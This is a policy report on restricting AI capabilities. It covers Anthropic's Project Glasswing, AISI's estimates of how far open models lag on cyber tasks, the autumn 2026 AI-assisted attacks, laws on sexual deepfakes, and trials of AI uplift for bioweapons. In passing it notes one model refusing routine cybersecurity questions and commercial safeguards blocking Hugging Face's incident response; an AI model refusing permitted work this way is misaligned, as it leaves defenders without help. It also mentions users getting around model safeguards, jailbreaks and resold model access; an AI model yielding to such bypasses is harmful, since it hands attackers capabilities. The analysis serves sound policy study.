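Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared its new model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The project also included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Claude Project Glasswing*). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but volunteer maintainers mostly needed people's time, and the donations that could pay for it were much smaller than the credits.

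Some independent experts accepted the reasoning, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote on launch day that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Two months later the cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not fully document (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

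By then Anthropic had begun to widen the group. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), it said it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had admitted. In October it merged Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security professionals and set up three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

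OpenAI started with a wider group of defenders. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives those who qualify access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, at a level that depends on their standing. Ee and Kraprayoon report that OpenAI calls this approach "controlled acceleration" and has proposed extending it to allied democracies.

Anthropic could watch its 50 partners closely, but most defenders had no access to its model. OpenAI gave more defenders access, but each additional account is one more that a criminal might steal or obtain by fraud. The risk is smaller than it was for Llama because the company keeps the weights.

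### How far behind open models are on cyber tasks

Managed access delays the spread of a capability only until someone publishes a model of similar ability. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of that delay for cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had done about as well.

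The first test had 70 short tasks, each exercising a particular skill. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

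The second test used simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole intrusion without help. The best-documented range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
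|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker, but an attacker may accept that because about 70 runs cost as much as one with Opus.

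The estimate has several limits. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked security skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

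The lag in months also does not show the jump that the closed models made in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step network and then stalled. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open developers would reproduce the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they had reproduced earlier ones.

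Later tests are consistent with that warning. Aspen Digital reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 after its July release. In preliminary results, it did better than GLM-5.2 and significantly worse than the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, then the best open model on an Epoch AI index, with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. Open models trail by only about three months in general. The longer lag does not show that the cyber gap widened after July, since Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

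Mythos Preview appeared on April 7, so a lag of four to seven months would put its open equivalent between early August and early November. Anthropic's forecast, counted from June, runs from December 2026 to June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate falls near where the first range ends and the second begins. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the top closed models of six to seven months before, which means late March to late April. That period includes the launch of Glasswing, but a similar index score doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 can find the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found. A defender planning in April would have been wise to expect an open equivalent in about six months.

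### What defenders did with the time

Companies that could repair their own software found and fixed many flaws in that time. In the first month or so, Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to these businesses fixing their own code.

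Results for open-source software are much worse. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, hired six security firms to check the findings and published the totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026) posted the first figures to a security mailing list in May, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
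| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, net of withdrawals, and the maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, and some reports describe bugs that are harmless or that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

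VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical and gives a lower count of repairs. It uses the ledger in which Anthropic records the status of individual findings. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, it found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Fixes had risen by only 15 since early September, while the number of suspected flaws had grown by nearly 12,000.

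KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked the review against the dashboard and found that the 217 patched flaws are part of the 629. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix has appeared after its report, whether or not the maintainers replied, while VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The difference matters most for the trend. VulnCheck's own September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), quoted a dashboard figure of 421 patches, so by Anthropic's count maintainers had added 208 in about two months, not 15. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh. Neither count includes what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners repaired in their own products. Even by the larger count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch after seven months.

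Some of the delay comes from the quality of the reports. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings its security firms reviewed were valid, but it counts flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't plan to fix (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The firms had also reviewed only a sixth of all findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who can't rely on Claude's severity ratings have to read every report.

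Reviewing vulnerability reports has become a burden for the developers of curl, a small program that many other programs use to move data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity and asked people to post them publicly instead, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

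In May, several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of projects that join and leaves them to triage the results. By then Anthropic had found over 29,000 suspected flaws, checked about 6,000, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. The service clears Anthropic's queue faster by moving the work to maintainers, who were already overloaded. KIberblick, a small scanning project, instead checks every finding and attaches a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic would need many more reviewers to do the same at its scale.

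Microsoft's monthly patch counts show how much a company with a large security staff can fix. Its monthly release covered 172 vulnerabilities in October 2025 (Rapid7, *Patch Tuesday*, 2025) and 418 in August 2026 (Marinho, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, 2026). The October 2026 total was over 1,400, more than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier full year, and the company credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). The figures do not separate flaws found by Mythos Preview from those found by models that anyone can use. They also count patches released, which customers still had to install.

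Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The patches may have come in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little value to criminals. The count leaves out flaws that Anthropic has reported privately but not yet made public, so it cannot show how dangerous the unpatched ones would be if someone else found them.

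### The attacks of autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

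The timing fits the spread of capable open models. GLM-5.2 appeared in June and Kimi K3 in July, and criminals would have needed some weeks to build tools around them. But other changes happened in the same months, and each calls for a different policy:

- Resold access to a closed model is a failure of account security, because someone has got past the developer's vetting. A ban on open weights would do nothing about it.
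- Better tools make old models more dangerous. Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings credited to Mythos with two weaker Claude models already on sale. Provos connected them to a harness, software that lets a model run programs and keep track of a long task. No limit on new releases can prevent gains of this kind, which Toner had warned about.
- Defenders published far more flaws than usual. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures in October that people nicknamed "Black October". Every disclosure gives attackers a target until the users install the patch, whatever model the attackers have.
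- Investigators were looking for AI, so they may have recognised its use in attacks that they would earlier have put down to people.

Nobody has published figures that separate these causes, but one attack suggests that open models aren't the whole explanation. In May, a month before GLM-5.2 came out, Google's threat researchers stopped an attack that relied on a previously unknown flaw, and they believed the attacker had used AI to exploit it.

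The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. If so, the attackers were not using the most advanced abilities, which Anthropic had held back. The autumn attacks are therefore poor evidence of whether restricting Mythos Preview worked. They are much better evidence that many organisations had not taken basic security measures by the time cheap attacks arrived. Agencies could help to settle whether the restriction worked by publishing which models the attackers used, as far as investigators can tell.

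### The US government's actions in June 2026

The administration also planned to use the delay to fix software flaws, according to *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official. American companies and agencies would use advanced models to fix as many as possible before adversaries had similar models. In line with this plan, President Trump's executive order of June 2 told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to strengthen federal networks, in addition to the voluntary review that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. CISA then ordered civilian agencies to first repair flaws that were exposed to the internet, already used by attackers, easy to exploit automatically and capable of the most damage.

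The June 12 ban on foreign nationals' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 interfered with this plan. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Ferren, the reported reasons for the change of course were that unauthorised people had got into restricted models and that users could in limited cases get around the safeguards on public ones. The first is more serious for managed access, which depends on keeping the model among approved users.

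Both models were available again on July 1. Anthropic then published tests of the same jailbreak on weaker commercial models, which cast doubt on how much the ban had protected anyone. The ban lasted eighteen days, or 8% to 15% of a buffer of four to seven months, so the direct loss to defenders was modest, and smaller still for those who had other models. Fable 5 had already drawn criticism for refusing cybersecurity questions and passing them to a less capable model.

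The unpredictability may have done more harm than the lost days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Aspen Digital says organisations now have to plan for losing their AI tools without warning. Late that month OpenAI, reportedly after negotiating with the administration, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models until CAISI had tested them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed any licence requirement.

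Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June 2 order called for, reportedly builds on a platform that Carnegie Mellon University designed for coordinating disclosures. Aspen Digital welcomed the clearinghouse but noted that officials had not explained how they would check patches, which flaws they would prioritize, or how they would help operators that lack the staff to fix them.

### Does restriction hurt defenders?

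Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers and defenders can use the same models, so the outcome depends on who adopts them faster. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, which they can scan before releasing it. They may also gain more from AI. A skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without it, so AI helps such a team less than it helps defenders who are currently losing.

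Saxe argues that restrictions mainly burden defenders. Attackers can use open models that are a few months behind the frontier and strip out their safeguards, and they have good reason to avoid closed models, whose developers watch for abuse. Saxe therefore wants closed models with strong cyber abilities to be widely available, with monitoring and quick responses to misuse. Saxe also wants American developers to release stronger open models, because otherwise the world's computers may come to depend on Chinese models. Saxe considers it hopeless to try to stop these abilities from spreading, because the United States and China would have to cooperate more closely than they have on anything comparable.

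Ondrejka (2026) argues in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that access rules bind only defenders, who have to go through procurement, compliance and audit, while attackers use stolen accounts and leaked models. The article discloses that Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and would profit from looser rules. But an incident at Hugging Face in July supports the argument. When its staff investigated an intrusion, the safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests because the evidence looked like an attack, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

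Some of Saxe's premises have held up poorly since July. Saxe wrote that the sky was not falling and that AI had mostly improved existing tactics. The second claim still matches what the NCSC reported in November, but the volume of attacks has since risen. Saxe also expected attackers to avoid closed models, but some pay for illegally resold access. And if skilled teams could already get in anywhere, AI mainly helps the much larger number of unskilled attackers, whom the comparison omits. Ondrejka concedes that reconstructing an attack takes the same skill as building it, and that criminals can steal a verified defender's credentials.

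Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon had set out a position between these in early June. They had coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report for a strategy that favours defence by keeping AI cyber capabilities from attackers where possible and actively getting them to defenders. They accept that managed access delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They still think it is worth having as a head start, but only if someone uses the time to do three things.

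The first is choosing which defenders to help first, since nobody can protect everyone in six months. One way is to start with firms that already protect many customers, such as cloud and managed-security providers. Another is to start where a failure would do the most damage, for example in water, electricity and transport, and prioritize the services that would take longest to restore. Anthropic's June expansion did some of both.

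The second is turning models into tools that a hospital or a water company can use. A raw model that lists possible flaws is little help to an operator with no security researchers. Ee and Kraprayoon want developers, equipment makers and national laboratories to build tools, test them on digital copies of real control systems, and let them act on their own only as they prove reliable. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated detection and patching for hospitals.

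Distribution also matters, because an organisation that has a good tool may still lack anyone to install and supervise it. One proposal is to send engineers to work inside such organisations, as Palantir does with its military customers. Commercial vendors have little reason to serve small utilities, so governments would have to pay for much of this work.

Glasswing's results fit this account better than they fit Saxe's. Access was enough for Mozilla and for companies fixing their own code, because they had engineers ready to act on what the model found. Volunteer maintainers received thousands of reports and left most of them unpatched, and wider access alone would have sent them more. Saxe is still right about what to fix first, including administrators' login pages open to the internet, accounts without a second login check, and old software with known flaws. Defenders can fix all of these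 without a frontier model, and the NCSC's findings suggest that doing so would have stopped most of the autumn's attacks.

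## Sexual deepfakes from open image models

People whose photographs are online have little means of stopping strangers from using AI models to turn them into sexual images, whereas a company can repair its software before an attacker finds the flaw. Open image models have made these images cheap to produce since 2022, and nobody can recall the models. Governments have not treated this spread as enough reason to stop restricting the capability. Since 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have added rules aimed at the people who make and share the images and at the companies that help them.

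### How the images became cheap

An open image model such as Stable Diffusion usually has no pictures of a given private person in its training data. Users can add that person's face by training a small add-on file on photographs of them. This takes little time on a good home computer, leaves the original model unchanged and produces a file that is easy to share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 image model variants that their makers had labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the study examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The 100 most popular files accounted for only about a tenth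 of the downloads, so demand extended well beyond a few celebrities.

Makers tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and far fewer "nude". Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave makers a reason to hide a model's sexual purpose, so the tags don't measure how many people used the models to make sexual images.

"Nudify" websites let a user with no skill upload a photograph of a clothed person and get back a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that turn uploaded photographs into sexual images or videos. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Most gave away a few images and then charged as little as $1 each.

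### Where the new restrictions apply

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and sharing images | Publishing them is a federal crime; state laws vary | Making and sharing them are both crimes | Member states' own criminal law |
| Removal by platforms | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Within 48 hours of a valid report | Platforms must act on notices, with no fixed deadline |
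| Nudify tools | No general federal ban; Minnesota has passed its own | A crime to make, adapt, supply or offer one | A ban on marketing, operating or using one |

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Its requirements for platforms took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces these requirements, says platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the requirements cover most services where users post their own content, and the penalty is $53,088 per violation.

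The Act does not ban the tools, so American officials have used other means against the websites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and the number grew to 22 within the next year and a half (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department seized sites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

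Britain went further in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. The Act makes it an offence to make or supply a nudify tool, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* adds that individuals can be criminally liable for failing to comply with the removal duty. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives June 29 as the date the Act would take effect. But the news site The Next Web later reported that the ban on the apps was planned for the end of the year, so the tool offence may start later than the rest.

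An amendment to the EU's AI Act, published in July, bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). The day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

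In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, criminalising the sharing of sexual deepfakes and requiring their removal are forms of adaptation, because they reduce harm no matter who has the models. Bans on nudify tools restrict access, but only to the easy way of making these images. Anyone willing to take more trouble can still run an open model on their own computer.

### What has changed so far

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of restrictions. It studies two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for fake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it. The paper examines activity on three other sites that host such images to see whether it fell or whether people moved there.

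For each site, the researchers estimated what would have happened without the two events by combining sections devoted to other kinds of pornography, weighted so that their past activity matched the deepfake section's as closely as possible. On the first site, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than estimated, and 111 more newly active contributors. On the second, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while sections for other fakes and for celebrities did not change significantly. A request board on the forum 4chan gained about 3,300 posts a week, compared with an average of about 10,300 over the whole study. The researchers repeated the calculation for the ordinary sections, and none diverged from its estimate as sharply as the deepfake sections did.

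Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites, but migration probably explains only part of the increase. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the first site gained about 2,500 more newly active contributors than expected, while an earlier study had counted only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes. (Someone who returned after two months' silence counted as newly active, so some people may appear twice.) Image models were also improving quickly, which would have raised activity in AI sections but not in ordinary ones, even without a new law. And the increase on the first site began in March, before the House voted. The study is good evidence that the events did not suppress sharing on these sites, but weak evidence that they increased it.

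It also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the removal duty. It found no sign of takedowns on the sites it covered, so it can't show the effect of enforcement.

Traffic to nudify sites has not fallen either. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which put the ten most popular sites at over 38 million visits in October 2026. The two groups may have chosen and counted sites differently, so their totals may not be comparable. Nine of Agora's ten sites were still online on the afternoon the EU ban took effect. That was too soon to judge the ban, but only about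 six million of the 38 million visits came from the EU, so even perfect enforcement there would leave most of the traffic.

Pressure on app stores has had a clearer effect. Searches by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, returned 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40% of them could show women nude or scantily clad (Campaign for Accountability's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*). After a later report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find such apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

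Removing the apps does not close the websites. The Institute found that 52% of visits to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to the address, 25% from search engines, 16% from links on other sites and about 6% from advertisements and social media. Search engines could therefore make a noticeable difference, and a larger one than the 25% suggests, because some people who now type the address must have first found it by searching. Advertising matters less, and Meta has struggled to keep these ads off its platforms. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reports that Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads, but more than half had promoted sites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company.

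Payment firms have even less influence over the sites. The Institute found that many display familiar card logos but send customers through cryptocurrency services. Some accept Telegram Stars, a currency of the messaging app Telegram that users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores, so Apple and Google could also act on payments.

There seem to be no public figures yet on how quickly platforms remove images under the Take It Down Act, how many requests they refuse, or how many complaints the FTC has received. No one has measured whether fewer people are becoming victims either, so claims that the Act has worked or failed are still guesses.

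### Casual users and determined ones

Extra effort, cost or risk can reduce the harm from sexual deepfakes even if they stop no determined users. Suppose casual users make 700 of every 1,000 images, and a rule prevents 60% of those but none of the images made by determined users. The total falls by 42%, and images that are never made can't be used to humiliate anyone. A rule that deterred only casual users would be nearly useless against a harm that one determined person could cause alone.

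Nobody knows the real proportions, but one episode suggests that convenience matters a great deal. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began letting users edit pictures and post the results directly on X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an avalanche of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that followed. Open image models had been available for more than three years by then, so Grok mostly made the process easier for these users. Some of them might otherwise have gone to a nudify site, but no count shows how many. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its app store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

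A small group of users makes many of the deepfake models on Civitai. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" models there, half had uploaded only one, while the rest averaged about 23 each and one person had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest that hosts could help slow the flow of new models by banning users. Cutting off payments would have little effect on this group, because the "Celebrity" models had earned only about $1,500 in tips in total.

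Model hosts can enforce a rule when they try. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic images of children, which the site prohibits, and Civitai has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Its rules on adults were looser, prohibiting sexual pictures of real people on the site but not models that could make them. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models or images, and some of these requests carried a warning about copying a real person's likeness. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found the warning on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones.

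Hugging Face has a stricter rule requiring the consent of anyone depicted, but enforces it weakly. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited tools that run image models on the site and found that only 3% moderated their own output. The article also notes that nudify bans target consumer apps, while the model behind an app can stay online.

Determined users can also make images for casual ones. On the 4chan board, people post a photograph and ask strangers to turn it into a sexual image. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86.1% were such requests, mostly about private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Someone who can no longer find a nudify site can ask there instead, and a few people with open models can fulfil many requests. Asking in public is slower and leaves a record, which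 will deter some people, but not an abusive former partner who is willing to wait for one image.

### Over-removal and lawful speech

The 48-hour rule gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful pictures. A platform that wrongly keeps an image risks a $53,088 penalty, while the Act protects one that removes lawful material in good faith. If a moderator thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $531, and checking it properly also costs money. The FTC cannot pursue every case, so the real expected penalty is lower, but it still exceeds the cost of deleting a stranger's post. People could use the process to remove news photographs, art or images that adult performers consented to.

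There is no public evidence yet of how often this happens. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC advises platforms to number each request and let people track its progress. Platforms could use the same records to publish how many requests they rejected and how many removals they reversed. Letting people appeal the removal of their posts would also help, and it would not have to delay the removal.

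Bans on tools risk blocking legitimate uses, because the same software also edits holiday photographs. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), a technology writer who thinks society should shun nudify apps, still called the law overbroad and clearly unconstitutional. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the EU ban but warned that it must not catch legitimate uses. The EU's final wording partly addresses this concern by excluding cartoons, invented people and anyone who has given explicit consent, but it is harder to apply to a general image editor that some customers misuse. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

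### Support for victims

Removal limits how many people see an image, but the victim usually has to find it and request removal. The FTC directs people to StopNCII.org, a free service that makes a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's device. It shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms, which can block matching copies. If a platform misses the 48-hour deadline, the victim can report it at a dedicated FTC site (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

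UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the British Act allows the government to set up a "do not share" list that would let platforms recognise abusive images. The list would spare victims from writing to each platform, but a mistaken entry could block a lawful picture on all of them, so the list needs its own way to correct errors.

Fingerprints work well against an image that people keep reposting but poorly against nudify tools, which can use the same photograph to make a new fake in seconds whose fingerprint isn't on the list. British courts can also order people convicted of intimate image abuse to delete the images they hold, and must now give reasons when they decide not to.

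## AI assistance with biological weapons

A single successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, so deterring casual users offers less protection than it does against sexual deepfakes, where each image does its own damage. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a deliberately engineered disease could be worse. Because of this potential harm, and because some of the defences take years to build, biology is the strongest case for restricting an AI capability for a long time. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely heavily on it in arguing for nonproliferation.

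A restriction that stops only some attackers can still help while few people are capable of an attack. If 20 groups try, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Stopping half of them from trying cuts that to under 10%. If 1,000 groups try with the same odds, at least one success is almost certain, and stopping half of them still leaves a 99% chance.

Restricting AI models matters mainly against individuals and small groups. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that distinguishes these attackers from state programmes. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other governments mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

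### Early trials and the first precautions

The first trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks found little effect. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants, half of them PhD-level biologists and half students. All of them had the internet, and some also had GPT-4. Graders scored their written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. That month the research organisation RAND reported that attack plans written with a language model were no more viable than plans written without one, although some participants had struggled with models that refused to answer.

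Models improved quickly after that. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In February 2025, OpenAI said in the safety report for its research agent Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This was a forecast based on tests of the model, not evidence that any novice had succeeded.

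Anthropic acted on similar evidence in May 2025. Participants in its trial spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those with Claude Opus 4. Each group had only about ten people, so the 2.5-fold difference is uncertain. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. These included tighter security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

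### Novices in the laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of the practical side, a randomised trial run by the research company Active Site in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 used the internet alone. Both groups worked on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

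Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more AI users than internet users reached the step.

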